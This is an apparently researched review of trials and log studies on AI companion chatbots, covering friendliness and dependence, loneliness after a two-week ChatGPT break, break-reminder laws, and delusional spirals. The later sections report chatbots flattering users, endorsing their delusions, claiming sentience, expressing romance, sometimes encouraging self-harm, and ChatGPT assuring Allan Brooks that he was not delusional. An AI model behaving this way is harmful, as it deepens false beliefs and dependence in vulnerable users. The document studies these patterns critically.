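At the end of the trial, the researchers told participants that the servers would shut down, and let them either say goodbye to the chatbot or finish immediately. After a month, 44% said goodbye, and the odds of doing so were twice as high as after a single conversation. Repeated conversations may have created attachment, but people who volunteer for a month of them may also be more inclined to say goodbye.

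The month-long participants also answered their final survey just after talking to the chatbot, while the others answered theirs after a month without it. The first group's greater interest in future AI companionship could therefore come from the conversation they had just had rather than from the full 20.

### Appeal that faded and sadness that grew

Most of the trial's main results compare the two friendlier settings (λ above 0) with the two colder ones (λ below 0). All ratings in the table are on a scale from 0 to 100.

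| Rating | Average difference, friendlier minus colder | Change over four weeks |
|---|---|---|
| Engaging | +7.4 | Difference fell from 11 points to 4 |
| Helpful | +0.2 (not significant) | Difference stayed about the same |
| Sad that the week's conversations were over | +6.0 | Rose in all groups, faster with friendlier versions |
| Felt connected and understood | +10.3 | Fell in all groups, faster with friendlier versions |
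| Likely to seek AI companionship in future | +5.8 | Compared at the end, adjusted for answers at the start |

Kirk and colleagues call the sadness "separation distress". It rose by an average of 1.9 points a week. The reported coefficients imply a rise of about 2.4 points a week with the friendlier versions and 1.5 with the colder ones. This difference was barely statistically significant (p = 0.045).

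Engagement, attachment and interest in future companionship peaked at a friendliness level (λ) of 0.5 and were lower for the friendliest version. When the researchers scored 100 existing models for friendliness, the median model released in 2025 corresponded to a λ of 0.28, closer to the peak than to either extreme.

People assigned to emotional conversations also scored 8.6 points higher on reliance on the chatbot than people assigned to politics, and this difference grew over the month. They expressed 7.5 points more interest in future AI companionship. Because topics were assigned at random, this is better evidence than surveys can give that emotional conversations make people want more of them. The result for reliance is less clear, because the questions were about discussing problems and acting on advice, which suit a conversation about a difficult marriage better than one about taxation.

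### Liking and wanting

Kirk and colleagues interpret these results using a distinction from addiction research between liking, the pleasure an experience gives, and wanting, the drive to seek it again. The two usually go together, but a smoker may crave cigarettes for years after ceasing to enjoy them.

The researchers used ratings of how engaging and likeable the chatbot was to measure liking, and sadness at the end of the week to measure wanting. They also treated goodbyes and interest in future companionship as signs of wanting. With the friendlier versions, liking fell while sadness rose. Kirk and colleagues regard this as an early signal of dependence because people wanted the conversations more as they enjoyed them less, and because their mental health did not improve.

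The researchers considered a more reassuring comparison with human relationships, in which excitement fades while attachment deepens. They rejected it because participants felt less understood by the chatbot as the weeks passed, whereas people normally feel more understood as a friendship deepens.

The researchers also sorted participants by whether their liking and wanting rose or fell. The pattern they associate with dependence, wanting the chatbot more while liking it less, appeared in 23% of participants. They estimated that one more person would show this pattern for every 23 people given a friendlier version instead of a colder one, and for every 11 who discussed emotional matters with a friendlier version instead of politics with a colder one.

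In the talk *Measuring AI Systems' Ability to Influence Humans*, Gausen (2025), a researcher at the AI Security Institute, describes longitudinal findings of this kind as "addiction-like patterns". Kirk and colleagues are more cautious. They note that people with severe addictions continue despite harm, which they did not observe in their participants. They also note that a stronger dose usually deepens an addiction, whereas their friendliest chatbot put people off.

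### A more benign reading

The changes in liking were small. Over the month, people's ratings of how engaging they found the friendlier versions fell by about three points out of 100. People also came to like the colder versions more, which accounted for more than half of the narrowing of the gap between the two. The friendlier versions may have become less engaging simply because their novelty wore off.

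The rise in sadness came mainly from the final week, when participants were about to lose the chatbot for good. People can be sad when something they enjoy ends without being dependent on it, and 93% of participants agreed that they had enjoyed the study. They might also be sadder to lose a friendlier chatbot because it was better company, so the difference between versions is equally consistent with enjoyment and dependence.

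The finding that 23% of participants came to want the chatbot more but like it less is also not evidence that a distinct group was becoming dependent. The researchers classified people only by the direction of change, so a tiny fall in liking counted as much as a large one. Wanting rose in 68% of participants and liking fell in 41%, so if the two were unrelated, about 28% would show both changes (0.68 × 0.41). The actual share was lower because people who came to like the chatbot more also tended to want it more. The difference between the randomly assigned versions is stronger evidence, though the friendlier versions started with higher ratings and so had more room to fall.

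Participants also could not act on a wish for more conversations, because the researchers fixed the schedule. Sadness and stated intentions are weaker evidence of dependence than returning to a chatbot even when it means losing sleep or time with friends. In the review that Dolan describes, researchers place involvement with chatbots and robots on a wide spectrum.

### Mental health after four weeks

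Kirk and colleagues measured depression, anxiety, general well-being, loneliness and social connection before and after the month, and combined the answers into scores for emotional and social health. The friendlier versions made no detectable difference to either score. The estimated effect on emotional health was zero, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.05 to 0.05 standard deviations, so an average effect large enough to matter in practice is unlikely.

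This null result comes from comparing friendly chatbots with cold ones. It doesn't show whether both helped or harmed people equally, because the trial had no randomly assigned group without a chatbot. The claim that a month of AI use gave no benefit depends partly on comparing people who used a chatbot for a month with people who had a single conversation.

One randomised comparison did show a difference. People who discussed emotional matters ended the month with emotional health 0.06 standard deviations lower than people who discussed politics. That difference would move a typical person from the 50th percentile to about the 48th.

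To test whether emotional conversations had done harm, the researchers compared both groups with participants who had a single conversation. The emotional group was no worse off than these participants, and the political group was better off. Kirk and colleagues therefore suggest that emotional conversations were a missed opportunity, not a direct harm. Their evidence is weak because participants were not randomly assigned between the studies. The political group's numbers are also inconsistent, since the reported gain of 0.09 standard deviations is near the bottom of its confidence interval (0.08 to 0.25) instead of near the middle.

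The effect may also have been temporary. Participants answered the final questions after their last conversation, and someone who had just spent ten minutes discussing a family quarrel might rate the past two weeks more negatively than someone who had been debating rail fares.

The friendlier versions improved mood in the short term. When adjusted for mood beforehand, people's mood was 2.5 points higher on a 100-point scale after talking to them than after talking to the colder versions. The difference shrank over the month.

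### Replika compared with word games

Unlike Kirk and colleagues' study, *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (Guingrich and Graziano, 2025) included a randomly assigned group that did not use a chatbot. It assigned 183 adults to chat with Replika or play word games such as Wordle for at least ten minutes a day over 21 days. Participants sent time-stamped screenshots as proof and did their task on 6.6 days a week on average. The analysis covers the 155 who finished, 78 with Replika and 77 with the games.

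The two groups did not differ significantly in loneliness, in social health (measured with a questionnaire about friendships, belonging and satisfaction with daily life), or in how they thought the task had affected their relationships. But with groups of this size, the study could not reliably detect a difference smaller than about 0.45 standard deviations, which is more than seven times the difference Kirk and colleagues found between emotional and political conversations.

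The Replika group expressed more desire for company and support than the players after one week and after two. On a scale from 1 to 5, they averaged 1.95 after a week, compared with 1.46 for the players. Guingrich and Graziano describe this as a desire to connect with other people, but the questions did not specify whose company participants wanted. The difference had disappeared by day 21.

Participants who saw Replika as more humanlike reported more helpful effects on their relationships with family and friends, but they did not score higher or lower on the social health questionnaire. Users' accounts of how a chatbot has affected their social lives may therefore be a poor guide to measurable change.

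Four weeks after the study ended, the researchers asked who had continued. Of the 65 people in each group who replied, 14 had gone on using Replika (22%) and 40 had gone on playing the games (62%). Six said they were still using Replika, compared with 26 still playing. Because people were free to stop, their behavior better indicates whether they wanted to continue than their stated intentions would. Most people do not develop a lasting habit after three weeks with a companion chatbot, or at least not with Replika.

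The study was also too small to rule out rare cases of compulsive use. If one person in 100 were prone to it, there would be a 46% chance that a group of 78 included no such person. Guingrich and Graziano compared 31 participants who had signs of vulnerability, such as loneliness, low self-esteem or mental health conditions, with the other 47 Replika users. The vulnerable participants did not report larger effects on their social lives, but a comparison this small could easily miss a moderate difference.

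### What a few minutes a day seems to do

Other experiments also suggest that moderate use has little effect on loneliness, at least in the general population. UBC's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026) describes a trial in which 296 new university students spent two weeks either texting another student, chatting with a supportive chatbot or writing one sentence a day in a journal. Only those who texted another student became less lonely. The chatbot was no better than the journal, so time spent with it could leave students worse off if it replaced contact with people.

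Severely lonely people may respond differently. *Interaction with the Replika social chatbot can alleviate loneliness, study finds* (Hedrih, 2025) reports that severely lonely Chinese students who used Replika became less lonely over one, three and five months than those who relied on standard psychological support. Regression to the mean would affect both groups, so it does not readily explain the difference.

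Effects may also depend on how the chatbot behaves. Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, randomly assigned 1,364 American adults to a flattering chatbot, a neutral one, a challenging one or none. Those with a chatbot had 12 conversations about personal dilemmas over three weeks. People with the flattering version were less satisfied with their real social lives than people with the neutral one (5.51 versus 5.70 on a seven-point scale), but they did not spend less time with others or report worse mood. This difference was small and came from an exploratory measure. Kirk and colleagues could have missed a similar effect because they did not ask about satisfaction with everyday social contact.

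A chatbot's memory seems to matter less than repeated conversation. Kirk and colleagues found that letting the chatbot remember earlier conversations had few effects. In *Tailored to you*, Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026) had 992 people seek relationship advice from a chatbot for 15 to 20 minutes a day over five days. Changes in how close people felt to the chatbot came mainly from repeated conversations, whether or not the researchers had personalised it. Everyone had the same number of conversations, though, so growing used to the study could explain part of the change.

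These trials make it unlikely that using a chatbot for about ten minutes a day over a few weeks causes large average harm to adults who are not in an acute crisis. They do not rule out small harms, larger harms in a minority, or attachment that takes longer than a month to affect someone's health.

### Why the results do not extend to hours a day or to crises

Participants in the British trial spent at most about three hours and 20 minutes in their regular conversations over the month, and those using Replika had to spend roughly the same time over three weeks. Someone who talks to a companion chatbot for four hours in one night exceeds that total. Ten minutes a day can hardly displace sleep, work or friendships, so neither trial tested the most obvious ways heavy use could cause harm. The conversations were also too short to show whether a chatbot's replies become more dangerous after several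 hours.

The trials were also far too small to study crises. At OpenAI's estimated weekly rate of suicidal planning or intent, about three of the 2,028 British participants would have shown signs of it in a given week, too few to compare five versions of a chatbot.

Researchers also have a duty to remove dangers that ordinary users may face. Kirk and colleagues monitored participants' welfare and gave them a button to end any conversation and report harm. When Akbulut and colleagues saw their chatbot making conversations increasingly emotional in a pilot, they rewrote its instructions before the main trial. These precautions make the results less applicable to someone in distress who is talking alone to a commercial chatbot.

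Finally, the British and Replika trials added conversations to whatever chatbot use people already had. In the British sample, 4% already used AI every day for company or emotional support before the trial. Assigning these people another ten minutes a day does not show how their existing use affects them.

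## The trial that made ChatGPT users stop for two weeks

Zhao and colleagues studied what happens when people stop using chatbots, whereas most of the experiments described so far had people talk to one. Between May and July 2026, they randomly assigned 306 American ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for fourteen days and another 319 to give them up for one day.

### Why stopping tests something that starting cannot

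Experiments that assign people ten extra minutes of chatbot conversation a day show what happens when someone takes up a new activity. They reveal little about a person who has taken every question about work, cooking and travel to ChatGPT for two years and no longer asks a colleague or a sister. Taking ChatGPT away gives that person a chance to return to asking other people. In Dolan's *A two-week break from ChatGPT reduces loneliness and boosts in-person socializing* (2026), the study's lead author, Dora Zhao, explains that many experiments had already studied people starting to use AI, and that the team wanted to study sustained use. Economists had used the same design to study Facebook. The design will become more useful for studying AI as fewer people remain who have never used it.

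If someone lost a friendship through years of relying on ChatGPT, two weeks without it would probably not restore the friendship, so the trial would not detect that harm. A break can also have effects of its own, such as pride in sticking to it.

To take part, people had to use ChatGPT for at least 15 minutes a day, have had an account for at least a month, and agree to abstain for $40 a week. Fifteen minutes is nearly three times the average in the OpenAI–MIT trial, but far less than the hours of daily use in the most serious cases. A browser extension blocked 36 AI websites and checked each person's ChatGPT account for messages sent from any device. It could not detect the use of another company's AI app on a phone, so the researchers relied on participants to report it. Among those who answered the survey at the end of the two weeks, 81% of the fourteen-day group and 92% of the one-day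 group had kept to their break.

The comparison group had to take a single day off ChatGPT, a task similar to the two-week break. This made it harder for participants to guess what the researchers expected and gave the two groups more similar reasons to stay in the study.

### Slightly less loneliness and no clear change in mood

The table shows how much more the fourteen-day group changed than the one-day group, in standard deviations. The last row compares the groups two weeks after the break ended, adjusted for loneliness at the start.

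| Outcome | Difference | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Loneliness | −0.10 | 0.03 |
| Support from friends and family | +0.10 | 0.02 |
| Frequency of contact in person | +0.18 | 0.02 |
| Satisfaction with social contact | +0.14 | 0.05 (just short of significance) |
| Social interactions per day, from daily surveys | +0.15 | 0.007 |
| Time spent socialising, from daily surveys | +0.13 | 0.08 |
| Time spent working, from daily surveys | −0.05 | 0.58 |
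| Loneliness two weeks after the break | −0.16 | 0.02 |

Zhao and colleagues found no significant effect on mood or general well-being, either during the break or two weeks later. They state in their abstract that the break increased time spent socialising, but the average difference was not significant. The gap between the groups did grow significantly, by 0.024 standard deviations a day.

A fall of 0.10 standard deviations would move a typical person from the 50th percentile of loneliness to the 46th. If one person were picked at random from each group, the one who had stopped for two weeks would be less lonely about 53% of the time, compared with 50% if the break had no effect. The p-value implies a 95% confidence interval from about −0.19 to −0.01, so the true effect could be nearly twice as large or close to zero.

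The interval for the later figure of 0.16 runs from about −0.30 to −0.03, which easily includes the earlier estimate, so the result does not show that the benefit grew after people went back to AI. The follow-up results for mood are about as imprecise, so an improvement of the same size could have gone undetected.

The researchers chose a sample size to detect a difference of at least 0.3 standard deviations. Surveying each person up to five times let them detect a smaller one, but an effect near the limit of what a study can detect tends to look larger than it is. In this trial, only an estimate of about 0.09 or more would be statistically significant. If the true effect were 0.05, any significant result in the expected direction would overstate it by at least three-quarters.

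The choice of analysis also matters for a result this close to the significance threshold. Zhao and colleagues had registered a plan to compare loneliness at the start and end of the two weeks, but switched to a model that used every survey. They report that a version of the planned comparison gave estimates of similar size and direction. However, the planned comparison would have been less precise. Judging by the precision of the follow-up comparison, an estimate of 0.10 from the planned analysis would have a p-value of around 0.12. The follow-up result also favours the fourteen-day group, which makes the evidence for a benefit stronger than that p-value alone, but the finding is not firm until someone repeats it.

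### Asking people instead of ChatGPT

*Living with AI Companions*, a year-long study of Character.AI users, linked intense use to less time with other people but could not show which came first. In this trial, users were randomly assigned to take a break before their social contact rose, so the break caused the rise, unless chance or biased answers produced the difference.

It is less certain whether the extra contact then reduced loneliness. People who spent more time socialising one week into the break, or were more satisfied with it, tended to be less lonely at the end. Using separate models, Zhao and colleagues estimate that time spent socialising accounted for 0.025 standard deviations of the fall in loneliness and satisfaction with it for 0.054. They adjusted for how people felt before the trial but not for how lonely they were after a week. People who already felt less lonely by then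 might have rated their social life more highly as a result.

When participants in the fourteen-day group described the effects themselves, about 42% of responses reported better social interactions, another 42% reported little or no change, and 9% reported worse or mixed ones. In 19% of responses, people had sought more contact with others. Only 8% explicitly mentioned turning to people for help or company they would otherwise have sought from AI, for example by asking relatives for recipes. A similar share mentioned having more free time or fewer distractions because they spent less time on their devices. If less time on devices was the main reason social interactions improved, giving up another screen activity might have worked as well.

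*Oops! ChatGPT is Temporarily Unavailable!* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) describes this switch in more detail. The researchers asked ten frequent users in South Korea to go without chatbots for four working days and write at least five diary entries a day. Participants had come to see their questions as a burden on other people. One habitually switched from ChatGPT to Grok, another chatbot, for a second opinion instead of asking a person. During the break, some did ask people, and two found the answers more helpful than a chatbot's. Others put tasks off or worked overtime. The study had ten participants and no comparison group, so the diaries can illustrate how a chatbot might replace small social exchanges but can't show how often it does.

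An experiment by Chow, Saha, Das Swain and colleagues had a similar result. According to iProfesional's *Un experimento sin ChatGPT midió menos soledad y más trato*, they showed imaginary work situations to 248 office workers and other professionals. Participants were less inclined to ask colleagues for help when the situation involved AI, especially with brainstorming. The experiment measured intentions, and people may behave differently at work.

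### Daily minutes and tenure

Zhao and colleagues found that the benefit of stopping did not vary with the daily minutes people had reported before the trial (coefficient 0.002, p = 0.97), although one might expect the heaviest users to gain most if time with ChatGPT causes loneliness. The benefit was larger for people who had held an account for longer (−0.109, p = 0.02).

If both coefficients are changes per standard deviation, stopping made a person with average tenure 0.10 standard deviations less lonely. It made someone whose tenure was one standard deviation longer about 0.21 standard deviations less lonely, and it did not help someone whose tenure was one standard deviation shorter.

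The result for minutes doesn't show that the amount of daily use is irrelevant. The p-value of 0.97 means only that the estimate was very close to zero, and its 95% confidence interval runs from roughly −0.09 to 0.09. Within that range, a person one standard deviation above average in daily use could gain anywhere from almost nothing to nearly twice as much from stopping as the average participant. The trial had an 80% chance of detecting a difference between heavier and lighter users only if it was at least about 0.13 per standard deviation of daily use, which is more than the whole average benefit.

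Errors in people's estimates of their own use make a real difference even harder to detect. If reported minutes had a correlation of 0.5 with actual minutes, a true coefficient of −0.10 would shrink to about −0.05. People can probably remember when they opened an account more accurately than how long they spend on ChatGPT each day, which may partly explain why tenure showed the stronger association. If the errors in the two coefficients are independent, the difference between them has a p-value of about 0.09, so the trial does not establish that tenure matters more than minutes.

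The finding on tenure has a different weakness, which is that Zhao and colleagues could not assign how long people had already used ChatGPT. They balanced the two groups by tenure, so the comparison between stopping and carrying on is fair among long-standing users. But people who signed up early may differ in age, job or circle of friends from those who signed up recently. For example, someone in a large office might have heard about ChatGPT early and also have plenty of colleagues to ask when they stop using it. That person would benefit more from a break even if long use had not affected them.

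Zhao and colleagues suggest that AI becomes more deeply embedded in people's routines over time. If so, minutes of use could be a poor measure of what ChatGPT replaces. Someone who spends a few minutes asking it ten quick questions that used to go to a flatmate loses ten short conversations, while a programmer who uses it two hours a day for code they would otherwise have written alone loses little contact with other people. This would explain why stopping helped regardless of daily minutes, but the researchers did not test it.

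The trial also compared stopping with continuing, so it gives no estimate of the effect of cutting down, for example from three hours a day to one. It included no one who reported less than 15 minutes of use a day, so it cannot show whether the lightest users would gain less from stopping.

### Who took part and who dropped out

Participants knew how long they had to abstain. Some may have expected a break from AI to bring them closer to other people, especially since they reported in daily surveys how many people they had interacted with. Their mood showed no clear change, which is slight evidence that they didn't simply give favourable answers to everything.

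Two weeks after the break, the fourteen-day group reported spending much less time on AI than the one-day group, by 0.43 standard deviations. But the ChatGPT records that 326 people shared showed no significant difference between the groups in minutes, messages or sessions. The fourteen-day group could still have cut back, since the records vary a great deal and cover only ChatGPT. They may also have overstated how much they had changed because they had just completed a long break. The loneliness scores are self-reported too, so this is more reason to doubt them.

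Everyone in the trial had agreed to give up AI for $40 a week. People unwilling to go two weeks without a chatbot would have refused, so the sample probably leaves out those with the strongest emotional dependence. It also includes few people who talk to ChatGPT mainly for company. About 84% used it most often for productivity, a fifth had never used AI socially, and relationships and personal reflection made up 3.2% of the topics in the conversations collected. The results therefore can't predict whether a lonely person who gives up a chatbot companion would start seeing more people, as these users did, or lose their main source of comfort.

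The groups also lost people at different rates. At the end of the two weeks, 86% of the fourteen-day group and 74% of the one-day group answered the survey. Two weeks later, 76% and 66% did. Money may explain the gap, since the fourteen-day group could earn an $80 bonus and the one-day group only $5.71.

If more people drop out of one group than the other, the break can seem to help even when it doesn't. If the fourteen-day group kept the same kinds of people as the one-day group, plus some who would have left without the larger bonus, these extra people would make up about 14% of the fourteen-day group's answers at the end of the fortnight. To produce the whole difference of 0.10, their loneliness would have to have fallen by about 0.7 standard deviations more than everyone else's for reasons unrelated to the break, which is unlikely. If it had fallen by 0.2 more, it would account for about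 a quarter of the difference. Zhao and colleagues used statistical methods to allow for missing answers, but these work only if the data on the people who left are enough to predict how they would have answered.

Some errors would make the benefit look too small. Nearly a fifth of the fourteen-day group broke the rules, and if they gained nothing, the effect among those who complied would be about 0.12 instead of 0.10. An OpenAI research grant helped pay participants, but the company had no part in the design or analysis, and the result was unfavorable to its product.

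### Break reminders in ChatGPT

Zhao and colleagues consider giving up AI impractical, given its benefits, and do not recommend it. Companies and legislators have chosen milder limits, but no published study seems to have measured whether any of these improves users' mental health or social lives.

ChatGPT has shown break reminders during long sessions since August 2025. OpenAI's *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025) describes a pop-up that asks whether this is a good time for a break and offers a button to keep chatting. OpenAI did not say how long a session must last to trigger the pop-up or give any evidence that it works.

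*What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries) reports that the idea for the reminder came from the OpenAI–MIT study. Some people at OpenAI thought the study was too small and not rigorous enough to act on, and the company adopted the idea only months later, after reports of severe harm to some users. The study could not rule out that lonely people simply talk to ChatGPT for longer, in which case a reminder could shorten their sessions without making them less lonely.

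OpenAI's figure for teenagers who stopped after a reminder has no comparison group. The company could create one by withholding the reminder from a random half of the accounts that would otherwise see it. It would need to measure total use over the following days, because a person who closes one conversation can open another ten minutes later. It would also need to ask about sleep, loneliness and dependence, since using ChatGPT less does little for the user if nothing else improves.

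Academic work on interrupting chatbot users has often had aims other than reducing use. *Probing How Users Interact with Turn-Level Design Frictions for AI Chatbots* (2026), for example, describes obstacles designed to make people think about a chatbot's answers and states that they were not meant to reduce use.

### Three-hour reminders in state law

Three American states have passed laws that require companion chatbots to display a message at least every three hours during a continuing conversation (California Legislature, *CA SB243*; The Indian Express, *How New York’s proposed law restricts AI chatbot interaction with children*; Mondaq, *Washington's New AI Companion Chatbot Law*, 2026).

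| State | In force from | Who must see it | Message |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York | November 2025 | All users | The chatbot is not human |
| California | January 2026 | Users the company knows are minors | Take a break; the chatbot is not human |
| Washington | January 2027 | All users | The content is AI-generated |

Only California's message mentions a break. All three laws base reminders on session length, so a teenager who chats for 40 minutes at a time, six times a day, might never see a repeat reminder. Few users may reach three hours. The developer of OpenCharacter, a small companion platform, told The Bureau of Investigative Journalism for *Meet the developers cashing in on AI intimacy* (2026) that its average user spent about 30 minutes a day there and the top 1% spent three to four hours. Even those users would see at most one reminder a day if they talked without stopping, and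 perhaps none if they spread out their time.

Linnea Laestadius and Celeste Campos-Castillo, who study public health and technology, doubt that reminding users they are talking to a chatbot will help. In *Reminding people they’re talking to chatbots may be ineffective or even harmful*, an opinion paper from the University of Wisconsin-Milwaukee, they point out that people attached to chatbots already know they are not talking to a human. Some confide in a chatbot because, unlike a person, it will not judge them or gossip. The researchers warn that a reminder could make an isolated person feel more alone. No trial of laws requiring such reminders has yet tested either this harm or the benefit legislators hope for.

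California's law requires companies to report each year, starting in 2027, on crisis referrals and their procedures for suicide and self-harm, according to Mondaq's *California Companion Chatbot Law Now In Effect* (2026). Those reports would not show whether users who saw the break reminder logged off or felt better the following week, so the law alone will not provide the missing evidence.

### Character.AI's ban on open-ended chat for minors

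Character.AI went further than any of these laws. In October 2025 it announced that it would ban users under 18 from open-ended conversations with its characters by 25 November (Bloomberg Government, *Character.AI to Ban Children From Talking to Its Chatbots*, 2025). Before the ban, it limited teenagers to two hours a day, according to eSafety, Australia's online safety regulator. No published evaluation shows how the limit or the ban affected young people's health.

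The existing evidence is anecdotal. Newser's *Teens Are Mourning Their AI Chatbots* (2025) quotes a teenager who wrote about crying for days. Such posts show that losing a chatbot can hurt, but teenagers who stopped without distress, or felt relieved, had less reason to post. *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* (2026) reports that some users supported stronger protection for minors but objected to abrupt, total bans because these also removed comfort and creative play.

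Some teenagers kept using Character.AI after the ban. *Restoration, Exploration and Transformation* (2026) describes the platform's age checks as easy to evade with a false date of birth. On Reddit, the Bureau of Investigative Journalism found many teenagers asking for alternatives and developers of small, lightly moderated apps recruiting them. If enough users moved to such apps, the ban could have increased harm while reducing use of Character.AI, but nobody has counted how many moved.

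Zhao and colleagues' results are a poor guide to how the ban affected teenagers on Character.AI. The trial's participants mostly used ChatGPT for practical tasks, volunteered to stop and knew they could return after two weeks. The teenagers had no choice, were given no return date and may have been close to the characters they lost.

Researchers could still learn from the ban by comparing users just under 18 with users who had just turned 18, before and after November 2025. Users who gave false ages or moved to other apps would make any effect harder to detect. If stopping reduced loneliness by 0.10 standard deviations, but half the younger group kept using chatbots on other apps and were no less lonely, the average difference between the groups would be 0.05 standard deviations. A simple comparison would then need about 6,300 users on each side of the age limit to have an 80% chance of detecting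 that difference.

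## Chat logs and patient records of people who became delusional

Delusions are too rare to study in the trials described so far, so researchers have started with people who already had delusions and read their messages to chatbots or their doctors' later notes.

### Nineteen people who said a chatbot had harmed them

Moore, Anthis and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, analysed 391,562 messages from 19 people whose chatbot use had reportedly harmed them psychologically. Some logs came through an online survey, advertised on social media and by word of mouth, that ran from September 2025 to January 2026. Others came through the Human Line Project, which has documented almost 300 delusional spirals, according to *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (2026). The researchers included only logs that showed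 signs of delusion.

The logs range from 125 to 121,415 messages, and two people contributed nearly half of all the messages. The median conversation had 14 messages, but 17 of the 19 people had at least one conversation of more than 500. The 11 logs that include dates span a median of 583 days, which may include many months of ordinary use before anything went wrong.

The researchers had no medical records, and only four participants gave their age and gender, but the messages suggest that many were vulnerable. In 15 of the 19 logs, the user apparently mentions their own diagnosed or suspected mental disorder in at least five messages. In 16, the user expresses loneliness or feeling cut off in at least five messages. These counts come from a language model that made some mistakes, and they do not show whether the isolation came before the heavy use or grew with it.

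### How a language model labelled the messages

After reading samples of the logs, the researchers drew up 53 codes, each describing something a message might do, and cut the list to 28. The codes cover flattery, affection between user and chatbot, delusional content, the user's mental health, and talk of suicide or violence. The researchers used Gemini 3 Flash, a Google model, to score how well each relevant code fitted each message on a scale from 0 to 10, with the three previous messages as context. For most codes, a score of 7 or more counted as a match.

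To check these labels, the researchers rated 560 messages by hand without seeing the model's answers. They used 20 messages for each code, ten that the model had flagged and ten chosen at random. Three people rated each message, and the model agreed with the majority 77.9% of the time. Some of that agreement would occur by chance. Given how often the model and the raters each applied the codes, they would have agreed on about 49% of messages even if their answers were unrelated. Cohen's kappa measures the agreement beyond chance as a share of the maximum possible:

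κ = (0.779 − 0.489) / (1 − 0.489) = 0.57

A kappa of 0 means agreement no better than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement. The human raters agreed with each other only slightly more (0.61, on a related measure for three raters), so applying the codes takes some judgement.

The model's mistakes were mostly false positives. Among the 280 randomly chosen messages, it found a match in 49, while the human majority found one in 25. Reliability also varied between codes. The shares below are averages across participants, so the two largest logs do not dominate them.

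| What the message does | Share of that side's messages | Model's matches that raters upheld |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot praises or encourages the user | 65.0% | 15 of 18 |
| Chatbot gives the user or their ideas grand significance | 37.5% | 4 of 13 |
| Chatbot endorses a delusion | 29.4% | 9 of 12 |
| Chatbot claims or implies that it is sentient | 21.2% | 13 of 14 |
| User expresses a delusion | 15.5% | 8 of 12 |
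| Chatbot expresses romantic interest | 9.1% | 11 of 12 |
| User expresses romantic interest | 5.8% | 9 of 12 |

The figure of 15.5% for delusional user messages could be too high or too low. Raters rejected a third of the matches they checked, but they found delusions in two of the eight messages the model had not flagged. Moore and colleagues also report that more than 45% of all messages showed signs of delusion. That broader category includes mystical themes and any suggestion that the chatbot has feelings, so the figure does not show that nearly half the messages expressed a firm false belief.

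The share of messages endorsing delusions was nearly twice as high for chatbots as for users. This does not show that the chatbots introduced the delusions. Their replies are often much longer than users' messages, so each reply has more chances to include a sentence that counts as endorsement.

Two researchers read every message that the model had flagged for suicidal thoughts and confirmed 69 of 81. Chatbots discouraged self-harm or suggested outside help in 56.4% of these cases, and encouraged or enabled self-harm in 9.9%. The 9.9% figure may be too high, because raters upheld only three of the ten such labels they checked.

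### Romance, sentience and longer conversations

Conversations ran more than twice as long after a message expressing romantic interest, from either side, as after other messages. After the chatbot claimed or implied that it was sentient, Moore and colleagues describe the rest of the conversation as "more than 50% as long", apparently meaning more than 50% longer. They estimated these differences with a separate regression for each code:

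log(messages remaining) = β₀ + β₁ × (1 if the code is present, otherwise 0) + β₂ × (fraction of the conversation completed) + error

Raising *e* to the power β₁ gives the ratio between the number of messages remaining with the code and without it.

This result means that romantic messages tend to appear in long conversations, but it does not show whether people talk for longer after a romantic message. The regression compares messages that are the same fraction of the way through their conversations, so a message with twice as many messages remaining comes from a conversation twice as long, including the part before it. For example, halfway through a 20-message chat, 10 messages remain, and halfway through a 200-message chat, 100 remain.

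Romance could keep people talking, but long conversations also give intimacy more time to develop. It may also be that people who use a chatbot as a partner tend to have long conversations anyway. The message counts give some support to this last possibility. If chatbots sent about half of all messages, roughly 23% of their messages were romantic, compared with an average of 9.1% when each participant counts equally. The people with the largest logs therefore received a disproportionate share of the romantic messages.

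Moore and colleagues write in their abstract that these topics "could promote or result from user over-engagement". In their conclusion, they write less carefully that relational themes "promoted" extremely long conversations, which the regression cannot establish. A stronger test would compare conversations by the same person that had all reached, for example, message 100, to see how much longer they lasted with and without a romantic message at that point. Even then, the person's mood at the time could explain both the romantic message and the conversation's length.

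### Why the logs cannot give a risk

To calculate the risk of heavy use, researchers need to know how many heavy users were unharmed, and this sample includes none of them. Suppose 100 people in a million become delusional and 90 of them have had a conversation of more than 500 messages, about the same proportion as in the 19 logs. The logs are equally consistent with 1% of unharmed users having had such a conversation and with 90%. At 1%, the risk among people who have had one is 0.9%, nearly 900 times the risk among everyone else. At 90%, the risk is 0.01% in both groups.

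Chatbots flattered these users in more than 70% of the chatbots' messages, but they may flatter unharmed users just as often. Moore and colleagues say that their codes describe what happened to these participants and cannot be used to distinguish delusional conversations from others. Moore told Dupré (2026), in *Huge Study of Chats Between Delusional Users and AI Finds Alarming Patterns*, that chatbots seem to encourage delusional spirals or at least play a role in them. The logs support this claim because they contain many replies that endorse a user's false belief.

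### Allan Brooks's three weeks in May 2025

The complete ChatGPT transcript of Allan Brooks, a corporate recruiter in his late forties who lived near Toronto, shows how such a belief can grow. Brooks came to believe that he had discovered a mathematical theory that could break the internet's encryption. He gave the transcript to *The New York Times*, whose account appears in DT Next's *Chatbots can go into a delusional spiral. Here’s how it happens*. He is also suing OpenAI, and his lawyers quote dated messages in the Tech Justice Law Project's *Amended Complaint* (2025). The case is part of a coordinated proceeding in California, and the lawyers' claims about what caused the episode remain allegations.

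| Date in 2025 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 6 May, afternoon | Brooks watches a video about pi with his son and asks ChatGPT to explain the number. |
| 6 May, around midnight | He asks whether he sounds delusional. ChatGPT says he is "not even remotely crazy". |
| First week | ChatGPT calls his ideas about numbers "revolutionary". He buys a subscription and names the chatbot Lawrence. |
| 13 May, 2:56 a.m. | He has asked whether ChatGPT is role-playing. It denies this and says he has cracked encryption keys. |
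| Following days | He warns the US National Security Agency and other bodies. When few reply, ChatGPT says that he is probably under surveillance. |
| 19 May | He says his brother thinks he is manic. ChatGPT tells him he is neither manic nor delusional. |
| By 24 May | Google's Gemini puts the chance that the discoveries are real at "approaching 0%", and the belief collapses. |

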